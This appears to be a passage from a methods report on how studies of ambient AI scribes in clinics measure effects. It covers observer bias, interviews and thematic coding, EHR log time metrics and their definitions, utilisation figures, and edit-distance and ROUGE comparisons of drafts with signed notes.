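People often behave better when they are observed, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the required occasions when an observer watched openly, and on 55% when the observer was covert. The gap was 11 percentage points for physicians and 41 points across all staff in outpatient clinics. In studies of consultations, the effect ranges from negligible to large. In one study reviewed in *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, quality scores were 13 points higher after observers arrived, while in another they hardly differed.

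Observers can try to avoid drawing attention. In *Association between doctor-patient familiarity and patient-centred care during general practitioner's consultations*, they wore white coats, sat in the least noticeable part of the room and avoided eye contact. Staying unnoticed is harder for an observer who has to see where the doctor is looking.

In the scribe studies, an observer was present both with and without the scribe, so the observer's effect on the doctor's behaviour would cancel out if it were the same size in each case. But it may have been larger with the scribe. A doctor who knows that someone is timing eye contact can look at the patient almost continuously if a scribe is taking notes, but still has to type without one. Some of Singapore's gain could therefore come from the combination of scribe and observer, and the gain might be smaller without an observer.

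The observers also knew when the scribe was running. This matters little when recording the time a patient enters the room, but expectations could bias an observer's judgement of whether a doctor is looking at the patient or just past them. The risk is greater when observers work for the organisation that built or promoted the tool, as they did at GOSH and may have in Singapore. Video would at least let a second person check the judgements.

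Few patients seem to object to being observed. At GOSH's observed sites, 95% of those invited agreed to take part in the phase without the scribe and 92% in the phase with it. In each phase, 17 people declined because they did not want an observer there.

### Evenings, and the cost of covering a clinic

Many doctors finish their notes in the evening, when an observer is no longer there to time them. Tan and colleagues therefore required clinicians to complete each note during the consultation or straight after it, and the Toronto simulation had a similar rule. This made the timings more complete, but some of those doctors may not normally work this way. Neither study could have detected a reduction in evening note-writing, even if that is a scribe's main benefit.

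Observation also takes a lot of work. GOSH DRIVE credits 17 observers, who together timed roughly 600 hours of consultations over a year. The five observers in Singapore covered two sessions per clinician, so one unusually difficult clinic could noticeably change a clinician's result.

Untimed observation takes less work than timing each task and lets researchers notice things that were not on a task list. Cresswell and colleagues combined interviews with 16 hours of untimed observation in the English Midlands, noting the setting, the equipment and what people did. They could not measure how long each action took, but they could describe how clinicians placed a phone close enough to pick up the conversation, held back from typing, and paused the recording between patients to ask the next one for consent.

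## What do interviews explain that numbers leave open?

Van Linschoten and colleagues found that when Dutch GPs used a scribe, their notes contained about a fifth fewer examination findings and measurements than before, although most sections of the notes grew longer. Interviews helped explain the drop, as almost all the GPs said that the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly and that they had to type that part themselves. The researchers attribute this to doctors not describing their findings aloud in enough detail. They also suspect that GPs put less effort into the missing part when the rest of the note is already written, but the GPs did not tell them this.

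Surveys can leave similar gaps. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* reports that most patients found the scribe helpful, but its questionnaire had no question about why some were less keen. The paper recommends interviews to find out.

### From a topic guide to themes

Researchers who study scribes mostly use semi-structured interviews. The interviewer works from a list of topics, called a topic guide, but can change the order, ask for an example or pursue an unexpected answer. Cresswell and colleagues wrote one guide for interviews before their NHS pilot in the English Midlands and another for interviews held about a month after it began. The first covered how people took notes and what they expected from the scribe. The second covered how the scribe compared with those expectations and what people did with any time they saved. Asking beforehand is useful because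 people who have come to like or dislike a tool may misremember what they had hoped for.

Researchers then code the transcripts, which means labelling each relevant passage with a short description of its subject. In the Dutch study, a GP's remark about forgetting to switch on the scribe would get the code "activating the tool". The researchers grouped related codes into six themes, including communication, workload and safety.

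Codes can come from a theory or earlier research (deductive coding) or from the transcripts themselves (inductive coding). Deductive codes make studies easier to compare, but researchers who use them can miss new findings. One Dutch GP said they made less small talk because the summaries became less accurate when the conversation wandered. A researcher with a ready-made code for "communication" might group that remark with comments about eye contact, although it describes a doctor changing how they talk to patients to suit the software. Many teams therefore combine the two approaches. Cresswell and colleagues coded their transcripts against an existing framework, then held a workshop on the themes that did not fit it.

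A second coder can show where a code is vague. In the Dutch study, one researcher coded the interviews and another used the finished list of codes on two of the transcripts. This tests whether someone else can apply the codes, but not whether they would have created the same ones. Blease and colleagues also used two coders for the written comments in their UK survey, but they warn that a second coder does not make the comments representative. The 29 GPs who commented wrote 689 words in total, which the researchers considered too little for a full thematic analysis.

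### How many interviews are enough?

A survey estimates how common a view is, so it needs a large sample chosen without regard to people's opinions. Researchers use interviews to explore the range of experiences and the reasons behind them, so they often choose people who are likely to differ. For *Listening to the note* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 clinicians at a large US academic medical centre and sought variety in specialty, number of notes, burnout and previous time spent on notes. A random sample of 24 might have included nobody with severe burnout.

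Many researchers stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Van Linschoten and colleagues reported reaching it with 48 patients. For the patient interviews at the University of Wisconsin, researchers required both code saturation, when no new topics come up, and meaning saturation, when further interviews no longer change their understanding of the topics already found.

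But saturation depends on who takes part. If ten enthusiasts give the same account, an eleventh will probably add little, and the researchers still won't have heard from a critic. Interviews that reach saturation can also miss rare but serious problems. Suppose one patient in 50 keeps quiet about domestic violence because a scribe is recording. A random sample of 48 patients would include no such person 38% of the time, and someone hiding violence may be especially unlikely to accept an interview. Most of the Dutch patients said the scribe did not inhibit them, but that is only limited reassurance about the few who might hold back.

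In 2016, Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed an alternative way to judge sample size, called information power. The more relevant information each participant can provide, the fewer participants a study needs. A small sample is easier to justify if the study has a narrow aim, participants whose experience closely matches it, an established theory to draw on, high-quality interviews and an analysis that examines a few cases in depth. By this standard, ten clinicians may be enough to explain why family doctors dislike a particular note template. Cresswell and colleagues asked the much broader question of how a regional health system adopts a scribe, and gathered data from 45 people, including managers, suppliers, doctors and medical secretaries.

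### Uneven use and patient refusals in Wisconsin

In 2024, 20 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system piloted a scribe made by Abridge, and ten of them gave interviews. Their use of the scribe varied widely, and *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes some reasons that had little to do with whether a clinician liked the software. Internet connections could be unreliable, and the scribe lacked templates for some specialties and types of visit. It also could not prepare orders or summarise a patient's history before the visit, so it helped less with work that depended on those tasks. Clinicians also differed in how they liked to write notes and how many quirks they would tolerate.

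A usage log could show the same low figure for a doctor who dislikes the drafts and a doctor with poor internet, but a better connection would help only the second. The Wisconsin team used the interviews to improve its training, technical support and workflows. The paper does not give the number of clinicians who raised each problem, so the interviews cannot show how much of the variation in use each problem caused.

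*Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), another US interview study, adds two practical barriers: some physicians had no compatible phone, and the scribe worked less well with patients who did not speak English.

One clinician in the Wisconsin pilot said that some patients refused the scribe because of privacy concerns, even after hearing how it worked. In the later randomised trial of 66 clinicians, 22 patients declined and 99.92% consented (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*).

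But consent may depend heavily on what patients are told. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 81.6% of patients consented after a basic description. The figure fell to 55.3% when the description covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Patients said their decision depended partly on how much they trusted their clinician, the health system and the industry. Many clinicians were unsure how the data were stored, so they might struggle to answer a hesitant patient's questions.

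### Where the freed time went

After the trial, the Wisconsin team interviewed ten of the 66 clinicians. The ten described concentrating more on patients, feeling less mental strain and producing better notes. Nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the software. This suggests they valued how the scribe improved their working day at least as much as the time it saved.

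The team also interviewed patients by video. It invited 856 people in random order through the online patient portal; 54 expressed interest and 20 took part. The researchers coded the transcripts using the Picker framework, an established set of principles about what matters to patients, and added codes drawn from the interviews. Patients described more attentive clinicians, clearer explanations and conversations that went beyond the problem they had come in with. Those broader conversations could use up some of the time saved on notes.

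The researchers invited patients at random, which kept them from picking satisfied ones, but patients still decided for themselves whether to take part. Only about 6% expressed interest, and about 2% took part. Patients who noticed no difference had little reason to reply, and a video call about AI may have put off those who were uncomfortable with technology.

In the Dutch interviews, one GP reported using the extra time to deal with more complaints in the same consultation, while others used it for practice work. Most patients noticed no change in how their GP interacted with them, often because they already felt well attended to.

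### A hundred clinicians on the Gold Coast

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of an Australian public health service. One hundred clinicians had licences, and they used the scribe in 7,499 consultations. Far fewer people reported on their experiences. The staff survey drew 43 replies and the patient survey 22, and six doctors gave 13 interviews, seven before the scribe arrived and six after. All six were "super users" who had helped plan the trial and given early feedback on the software.

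The median clinician used the scribe in only two consultations a week. Five specialties, with 47 clinicians between them, accounted for about 82% of the consultations. Endocrinology clinicians averaged 162 consultations each over the trial, compared with seven for orthopaedic clinicians. Memon and colleagues attribute the low orthopaedic use to junior doctors usually writing the notes and preferring to keep them brief. This is plausible, but the published quotations do not give the speaker's specialty, so readers cannot tell whether anyone from orthopaedics said it. One doctor who answered the survey said there was no time to adjust a template while patients were waiting, a reason that could apply in any clinic.

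The interviews are especially useful for interpreting the study's best-known figure, 58%, which is the average score for overlap in wording between 21 pairs of draft and final notes. Memon and colleagues write that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs "without modification", but most of the words can match even when the doctor has changed the treatment plan. In one published example that scored 62%, the final plan left out a scheduled colonoscopy and added a continuing course of antibiotics.

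A low overlap score does not necessarily mean the draft was poor. Doctors explained that they added details from old records that nobody had mentioned in the consultation. They might also describe a scan to the patient in general terms but give the GP the precise findings. Endocrinology clinicians used the scribe more than anyone else, yet their notes had lower overlap scores.

More worryingly, one doctor could not remember a passage in the draft well enough to confirm it. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down," the doctor said, adding that checking could take as long as writing the note. In the survey, 47% of respondents reported fabrications, but a doctor who cannot remember the conversation may not recognise a fabrication.

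Another doctor used to write very short letters for Australia's disability insurance scheme and now sends comprehensive summaries. A log might show little or no time saved on those letters, because the doctor has used the time to improve them.

Memon and colleagues argue that the agreement between their interviews and their other data supports the findings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they interviewed only super users and 57 of the 100 clinicians did not answer the survey. They also conclude that the scribe eased burnout, partly by reducing overtime, but the study included no burnout scale or record of working hours.

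### Who accepts the invitation, and who asks the questions

Of the ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial, seven were very positive about the scribe and three had mixed but improving views. These counts are weak evidence of what clinicians in general think, because the trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, and the ten interviewed used it in most or nearly all of their consultations. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the plausible range for the share of very positive clinicians would be roughly 40% to 90%. The reasons they gave may still be informative.

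Cresswell and colleagues interviewed some people who had stopped using a scribe, a group that is easy to miss. Those in primary care mainly blamed limited functions, inaccurate text and templates that were hard to change. One GP complained that reading the generated summary of a patient's previous consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. None of the participants supported a full rollout of the integrated scribe at that stage. The Midlands pilot was short and used a different product, so the choice of interviewees is not the only reason its findings differ from Wisconsin's.

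Cresswell and colleagues also interviewed medical secretaries, some of whom had to help restructure the drafts and add missing information. Researchers who measured only doctors' time could count this work as time saved.

Finding clinicians who have stopped using a scribe should not be difficult. The Wisconsin pilot already used its software data to identify clinicians with low use and offer them help. Researchers could use the same data to invite clinicians for interviews, starting with those whose use had fallen to zero.

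What people say may also depend on who interviews them. As at Babylon, clinicians on the Gold Coast may have held back criticism because their interviewer worked for the health service running the trial. The Wisconsin pilot paper lists Abridge among its authors' affiliations, although Abridge did not fund the later trial. University researchers ran the Midlands interviews, but the pilot's managers helped develop the questions and supplied participants' contact details. Some participants there also asked to be interviewed together, and a secretary may be reluctant to contradict a doctor who is present.

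### When interviews and logs disagree

In the Wisconsin interviews, clinicians described work outside work as "rare" once they had the scribe. But the logs for all 66 clinicians showed that the scribe reduced it by only about 11 minutes per eight-hour workday, after the analysts removed extreme values caused by their data processing. The confidence interval ran from a 23-minute reduction to no change.

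Both findings could be right. A doctor who says late work is rare may mean writing notes at home, while the log also includes answering messages and reading test results. Researchers should first check whether the interview and the log cover the same work over the same period.

Researchers should then compare the ten interviewees' answers with the same people's logs. If the logs show a large fall in late work, the scribe may have helped them more than the average participant. If they seldom worked late before the trial, "rare" is an accurate description of their late work but not evidence of a benefit. If they still work late as often as before, researchers can show them their logs and ask what they meant. The log might be wrong, or a doctor might now find an hour of evening work less tiring. In each case, the study should report both the interview and log findings, and should not use a quotation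 to make an uncertain number seem more certain.

In interviews, some patients told Van Linschoten and colleagues that the GP had paid them more attention or made more eye contact, but questionnaire scores for communication hardly changed (a difference of 0.11 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.33). The researchers concluded that any improvement probably affected only some patients. This explanation fits both results, and they could test it by checking whether the patients who described more attention also had higher questionnaire scores.

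## What do software logs count as time and use?

Log figures, such as the 11-minute fall in late work in the Wisconsin trial, come from lists of timestamped actions, such as opening a note, signing an order or closing a message. Melnick, Ong and colleagues explain in *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data* (2021) that the logs were meant to reveal improper access to patients' records. To turn them into minutes, someone must decide which task each action belongs to and whether a gap between actions means that the clinician was reading or had left the room. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022), Rule, Melnick and Apathy reviewed 102 studies based on such logs and found that these choices varied widely.

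### When the clock stops

Many scribe studies use Signal, a tool from the EHR company Epic that summarises each clinician's activity. Signal counts time while the user is typing, clicking or moving the mouse, and stops after five seconds without any of these. Cerner, another large EHR vendor, counts the time between two actions if they are less than 45 seconds apart. It also treats a minute as active if it contains more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement.

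Researchers who work from raw logs have used cut-offs between 30 seconds and five minutes. They may need longer cut-offs because raw logs contain fewer events. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* allowed gaps of up to a minute in logs that averaged about one event every six seconds across active and idle time. A five-second rule would have excluded much ordinary work.

Signal stops counting time soon after the doctor stops using the mouse, so it should include little of the idle time with a window open that Tan and colleagues worried logs count.

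Signal also sorts active time by the function in use. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* lists documentation, chart review, orders and the message inbox, and groups everything else, such as scheduling, as "other". Time in notes is the active time in the note-writing screens, and total EHR time is the active time across all screens. If a doctor doubts a line in the draft and opens last month's clinic letter to check it, that time probably counts as chart review. A study of scribes should report both measures, because time in notes would miss that part of the checking.

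### Typing registers better than reading

A scribe replaces much of a doctor's typing with reading, and a five-second rule counts nearly all of the typing but can miss most of the reading. Suppose a doctor used to type each note in five minutes. With the scribe, the doctor reads the draft for three minutes, moving the mouse every 20 seconds, and types corrections for one minute, which saves one minute in total. Signal would count nearly all of the original five minutes, but only the minute of typing and at most 45 seconds of the reading, so it would show a saving of about three and a quarter minutes. Cerner's 45-second rule would count all the reading and show the correct saving of one minute.

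The numbers are invented, but the undercounting of reading is a recognised problem. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2023) argue in *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload Outside Time Scheduled With Patients* that both vendors' rules probably miss some reading, and they point out that neither vendor has published a validation. According to one study in Rule and colleagues' review, Cerner's rule has been compared with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but the results are unpublished. Only eight of the 102 studies in the review reported validating any of their measures, and one of those eight checked logged time against screen recordings.

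Rule and colleagues recommend testing whether the measures are equally valid for clinicians with and without scribes. If a log undercounts everyone's work by the same proportion, the percentage saved will still be right. But if it undercounts more once clinicians use a scribe, some of the apparent saving comes from how the log counts time.

*Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* describes one way to improve the rules. The researchers trained software to recognise tasks and activity in recordings of clinicians' screens, then compared its output with clinicians' own annotations of 86 minutes of real work. The software classified time by task with 94% accuracy, but it measured active time less accurately for writing notes than for reviewing results, where the screen changes more obviously. Its estimates improved when the researchers used a shorter idle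 cut-off than they had first chosen. The best cut-off may therefore differ between tasks, and a single rule for the whole EHR may measure note-writing poorly.

Work done outside the EHR is even harder to measure. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, studied 125 clinicians in Chicago who recorded visits on their own devices using the vendor's app. They could then review the draft and transfer it to the EHR. Any checking they did in the app would not appear in Signal. The study found a reduction of 1.8 minutes in time in notes per appointment, so one minute of unlogged checking per appointment would cancel more than half of it. The vendor could supply the missing time if its app recorded how long each draft was open, although an open draft doesn't prove that anyone was reading it.

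### Work outside work can happen at two in the afternoon

In Epic's data, "work outside work" includes time outside scheduled hours on days with appointments and all time on days without any. Scheduled hours run from 30 minutes before the first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. If a doctor has no clinic on Wednesday and spends the morning in the office writing letters, that time counts as work outside work, even if the hospital pays for it as administrative time.

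Epic also reports "pajama time", which *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* defines as charting before 7 am or after 5:30 pm on weekdays, or outside scheduled hours at weekends and on holidays. By that definition, charting during a Tuesday evening clinic counts as pajama time, even though the doctor is seeing patients.

A doctor might have a clinic from 8 am to noon, then work in the EHR for 20 minutes from 12:10 pm, an hour from 2 pm and half an hour from 9 pm. Epic would record 90 minutes outside scheduled hours because it excludes the first session, which falls within the 30-minute buffer. Pajama time would be 30 minutes, as it includes only the evening session. Arndt and colleagues would count all work outside the appointments, which is 110 minutes. If a scribe removed the evening session, pajama time would fall by 100%, Epic's time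 outside scheduled hours by 33% and Arndt and colleagues' measure by 27%.

The buffers also make measured outside work depend on how physicians schedule their clinics. Arndt and colleagues describe two physicians who each see patients for 24 hours a week and work identically in the EHR. One spreads the clinics over five days and the other fits them into three. Epic excludes an hour of buffer time on each clinic day, which is five hours for the first physician and three for the second, so the second appears to do two more hours of outside work. The same distortion could affect a scribe study if clinicians rearranged their clinics during the study.

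Epic treats a gap between two appointments differently from a free afternoon. If a doctor sees patients until 10 am, answers messages during an hour-long meeting, and then sees patients until noon, Epic leaves that hour out of its outside-hours figure. Arndt and colleagues would include it. Their version is more consistent and suits their purpose of measuring all the EHR work that clinic hours generate. But it is a poor measure of evening work, so a study that claims a scribe reduces evening work should also report a clock-based figure.

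Comparisons between vendors are riskier. Melnick and colleagues calculated work outside work for physicians at Yale, which used Epic, and at MedStar, which used Cerner. The results differed greatly, but the researchers attributed this to the definitions and scheduling data, and warned against concluding that doctors at one site really worked more.

The choice of time window also affects the time savings measured in emergency departments. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the scribe was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation per patient during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it. A log that stopped at the end of the shift would have overstated the saving.

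### Three denominators for the same week

Researchers need to divide the minutes by something, because a doctor with more patients will usually write more. Rule and colleagues found 14 denominators, of which days were the most common, followed by appointments and patients. The choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose a doctor has 24 scheduled hours both in a week before getting a scribe and in a week afterwards, but sees more patients in the second week. Some of the doctor's notes record phone calls, so there are more notes than visits.

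| | Before | With scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in notes | 480 | 504 | +5% |
| Visits | 60 | 70 | +17% |
| Notes | 80 | 84 | +5% |
| Minutes per visit | 8.0 | 7.2 | −10% |
| Minutes per note | 6.0 | 6.0 | None |
| Minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 160 | 168 | +5% |

All three results are correct. The doctor spends less time on notes for each patient but more over the week. A manager interested in capacity might prefer the first figure, while a doctor hoping for a shorter day would care more about the last.

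When the number of visits a day hardly changes, time in notes per appointment and per day change by similar percentages. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting in a Single Medical Group*, found that time in notes among frequent users in Hawaii fell by 21% on both measures. Dividing the average time per day by the average time per appointment suggests about nine appointments a day in both periods.

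Dividing EHR time by visits can greatly overstate the time per visit for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Signal counts their visits only when they see the patient independently, but counts their EHR time either way, according to *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners*. A nurse practitioner who sees ten patients alone and ten with a physician, and spends six minutes on each note, would appear to spend 12 minutes on notes per visit.

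Scheduled hours avoid that problem. The usual calculation divides EHR time by the hours scheduled with patients and multiplies by eight. At Yale, the scheduled hours included appointments that patients cancelled or missed, so an empty slot did not reduce the hours counted. But the method can inflate the figure for anyone with little clinic time. In the five-centre study, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), residents averaged about 14 hours of EHR time per eight scheduled hours before adoption, and attending physicians about seven. Residents may well be slower, but they also had only eight or nine outpatient visits a week, so any EHR work unrelated to those visits would be divided by very few hours.

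### The extreme values in the Wisconsin trial

The Wisconsin team converted its time measures to an eight-hour workday, and Afshar and Baumann report that the conversion created artificial outliers. For example, if a clinician had one scheduled hour and did two hours of other EHR work that day, scaling to eight scheduled hours would turn those two hours into 16.

A few such values can distort an average. Suppose 97 of 100 daily records show one hour of work outside work and the other three show 20. The average is 1.57 hours, and those three records supply 38% of the total. If they fall mostly in the period before the scribe was introduced, even by chance, the scribe will appear to have greatly reduced work outside work.

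Afshar and Baumann therefore repeated the analysis without the highest values. Without the top 3% of observations, the estimated effect on work outside work was −0.19 hours (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 0.00), the 11-minute reduction already mentioned, and was no longer statistically significant. Without the top 0.5%, the effect on time in notes was −0.34 hours (−0.43 to −0.25), or about 20 minutes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the trial's main estimate for documentation time as −0.36 hours, so removing the outliers hardly changed it.

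The evidence for a saving is therefore much stronger for note-writing than for work outside work. Work outside work may still have fallen, since the interval allows a larger reduction. Its check was also more severe, because the team removed a share of observations six times as large as for note-writing.

Trimming may remove real values, because work outside work is skewed even in ordinary data. Among the 573 physicians Melnick and colleagues studied, a minority did far more of it than the rest, so the mean was 0.93 hours per eight scheduled hours while the median was 0.53. If a scribe helps mainly by preventing occasional very long evenings of work, dropping the top 3% of values would hide much of its benefit.

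Melnick and colleagues included only physicians with at least 30 clinic hours in the month and at least one hour in the EHR. Fewer than ten outliers remained in each health system, and a manual check confirmed that they were genuine. Setting a minimum number of clinic hours in advance is safer than trimming outliers because it does not depend on how late anyone worked, but the results then do not apply to clinicians who hold few clinics. Some of these clinicians are missing from after-hours data anyway. In Chicago, Epic did not calculate after-hours time for clinicians averaging five or fewer appointments a week.

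### Utilisation, and who counts as a high user

Utilisation is a fraction, so it also depends on the choice of denominator. The Chicago clinicians used the scribe in 19,486 of 40,350 encounters, or 48.3%. The median clinician used it in 41.6%. The first figure gives more weight to clinicians with many visits, while the second counts every clinician equally. Pearlman and colleagues also excluded people who had signed up but never used the scribe, which raises both figures. A health system deciding how many licences to buy would want to include those people.

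The measured rate of use also depends on which visits count as eligible. Afshar and Baumann report a median of 71% in the Wisconsin trial, weighted by the number of notes each clinician wrote. Later, when 556 clinicians had the scribe, they used it for 64.2% of "applicable" notes. The two calculations differ too much to show whether enthusiasm faded as the scribe reached less eager clinicians.

An overall percentage can also hide how few people do most of the recording. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where clinicians used a scribe in 11.2% of 8,740 eligible encounters. The top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of the encounters that used it, so an average across those encounters mostly describes that small group.

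Researchers often report results separately for "high users", but the term has no standard definition. Harvey and colleagues required use in at least 60% of notes, which 45 of their 79 clinicians achieved. They note that most studies set the threshold at 60% to 70%, while one large study used the top third of users. Rotenstein and colleagues chose 50% of visits. A clinician who records 55% of visits would be a high user in Rotenstein's study but not in Harvey's. In the Chicago study, the same clinician would fall in the second-highest quarter, which ran from 42% to 80%.

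Some vendors could not tell Rotenstein and colleagues how often each clinician used the scribe. Of the 1,809 adopters, 577 were high users, 780 were lighter users and 452 had unknown use. The researchers combined the last two groups as "low or medium" users, although some of the 452 may have used the scribe constantly. They report that only about 32% of adopters were high users, but the share was about 43% among those with known use.

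Harvey and colleagues reported log results only for high users, so their 21% reduction in time in notes leaves out the 34 clinicians who used the scribe less. It cannot be used to estimate what a medical group would gain by giving the scribe to everyone.

### Why heavy users may save more

Heavy users usually show larger savings. In Chicago, the median time in notes fell by 3.7 minutes per appointment in the quarter of clinicians who used the scribe most, by 0.5 minutes in the next quarter and by 0.1 minutes in the one below that. Some of this difference is expected, because if a scribe saves two minutes each time it is used, a clinician who uses it in 80% of visits will save more per average visit than one who uses it in 20%. An effective scribe would produce this pattern, but it could also have other causes.

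Heavier and lighter users already differed before they had the scribe. The heaviest users in Chicago started at a median of 10.5 minutes in notes per appointment, compared with 7.8 in each of the next two quarters of users, so they had more time to save. Some may also have had an unusually slow three months at baseline, in which case their times would probably have fallen without the scribe. High users in the five-centre study also began with more documentation time (2.85 hours per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.61 for the other adopters) and more visits per week.

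Clinicians may also use a scribe more because it saves them time, and give up on it if they have to rewrite its drafts. Suppose the scribe saves a family doctor three minutes a visit but saves a psychiatrist nothing, because the psychiatrist's notes depend on impressions that nobody says aloud. The family doctor might use it in 80% of visits and the psychiatrist in 20%. A chart would then show time savings rising steeply with use, but persuading the psychiatrist to record more visits would only produce more drafts to rewrite.

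## What do clinicians' edits reveal about the drafts?

Researchers compare the scribe's draft with the signed note to learn what the clinician did with the draft. A usage log can show that a psychiatrist used the scribe in a fifth of visits, but not how the psychiatrist handled each draft. Where computers have stored both texts, the comparison takes little effort and can cover tens of thousands of visits without an observer in the clinic, but it is easy to read too much into the results.

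### Scoring a two-sentence note

Suppose a scribe drafts this note: "Patient has chest pain on exertion. No history of diabetes." Before signing, the doctor changes it to: "Patient has chest pain at rest. History of diabetes."

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The doctor replaced "on" with "at" and "exertion" with "rest", and deleted "No", so the edit distance, counted in words, is 3. The draft has ten words, so the edit rate is 30%. Some researchers count characters instead.

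ROUGE-L recall measures overlap by finding the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Here that series, called the longest common subsequence, is "patient has chest pain history of diabetes". It has seven words and the signed note has nine, so the recall is 7/9, or 78%.

The table adds two other notes that a doctor might have signed after receiving the same draft.

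| Signed note | Edit distance | Edits as share of draft length | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has chest pain at rest. History of diabetes. | 3 | 30% | 78% |
| Exertional chest pain. Not diabetic. | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| Chest pain on exertion. No diabetes. | 4 | 40% | 100% |

The first doctor corrected two serious mistakes, yet this note has the lowest edit distance of the three. Chest pain at rest can be more urgent than pain on exertion, and deleting the word "No" reversed the patient's history. The second doctor agreed with every fact in the draft but scores as a heavy editor because of a terser writing style.

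If the third doctor had never opened the draft and had typed the note from memory, the overlap would still be 100%, because all six words happen to appear in the draft in the same order. For the same reason, we can't tell from Babylon's overlap figures how much text doctors took from the drafts.

Percentages from different studies may also have different denominators. Morse and colleagues divided the number of character edits by the length of the draft. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor divided the number of word edits by the length of the signed note. The vendor's formula gives 160% for the second doctor in the table.

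### Lay terms and hedges at UC Irvine

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have published several analyses of drafts and signed notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the one on everyday language, examined 34,726 encounters by 241 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. The health record's audit trail had kept both versions of each note. The researchers joined all the text that shared a note number and section label, then compared each section of the draft with the same section of the signed note, which produced 71,173 pairs.

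They searched the pairs with a dictionary that links lay terms to clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". They counted a swap when the lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical partner newly appeared there. They found 7,576 swaps, in 5.8% of sections. The paper reports that this is 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted, but its own totals give about 0.7%. The most frequent swaps included "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", which hardly make a note more technical.

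Clinicians mostly cut text from the drafts. Lay terms fell by 28% between draft and signed note, and clinical terms by 29%, so the balance between the two barely changed. Cho and colleagues conclude that the drafts were too wordy and that clinicians condensed them more than they translated between lay and clinical language.

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied words that signal uncertainty, such as "likely" and "may", in a different set of 62,811 section pairs from two vendors' scribes. Their software matched similar sentences in the draft and the signed note. It counted near-identical pairs as unchanged, fairly similar pairs as rewrites, and sentences with no close match as deleted or inserted.

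In the passages they rewrote, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. The most common substitution, made 71 times, was changing "likely" to "possibly". Of the 6,568 sections with a relevant edit, 3,440 became more uncertain and 2,516 became more certain. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards greater caution.

The evidence that clinicians' rewrites added uncertainty is weaker than the totals suggest, because the rewritten passages also grew longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. They contained about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. The list used to count these terms also had 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, and it treated "or" and "if" as hedging terms, so a doctor who added detail without becoming any less sure could easily score as more uncertain. Clinicians also rewrote far fewer sentences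 (52,542) than they deleted (216,199) or inserted (165,939).

### Reading the edits by hand

Computers can find words such as "likely" far more easily than they can recognise a corrected dose, so eight coders read 713 edits in 200 Irvine notes for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Of these edits, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in several groups. Only 7% switched between lay and technical wording, and 4% changed how certain a statement sounded. The coders' agreement was moderate (kappa 0.57), but the gap between these last two groups and the others is large enough to suggest that the two computer searches covered a small part of what clinicians edit.

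Many of the clinical edits were short. One changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a usable twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. Another changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Neither would add much to an edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed.

The coders had no recordings, so they could not tell whether a draft was wrong or why the clinician had changed it. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages cannot show how often a draft needed no edits.

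### The reasons clinicians give

The same team showed 30 Irvine clinicians examples of edits and asked why a clinician would make them. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 of the 30 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review. Twenty-five mentioned detail that their specialty needs, 25 billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 17 protecting the accuracy of the record. Clinicians therefore have several reasons to change a draft that contains no mistakes, though the study counted clinicians rather than edits, so it can't show which reason is behind most edits.

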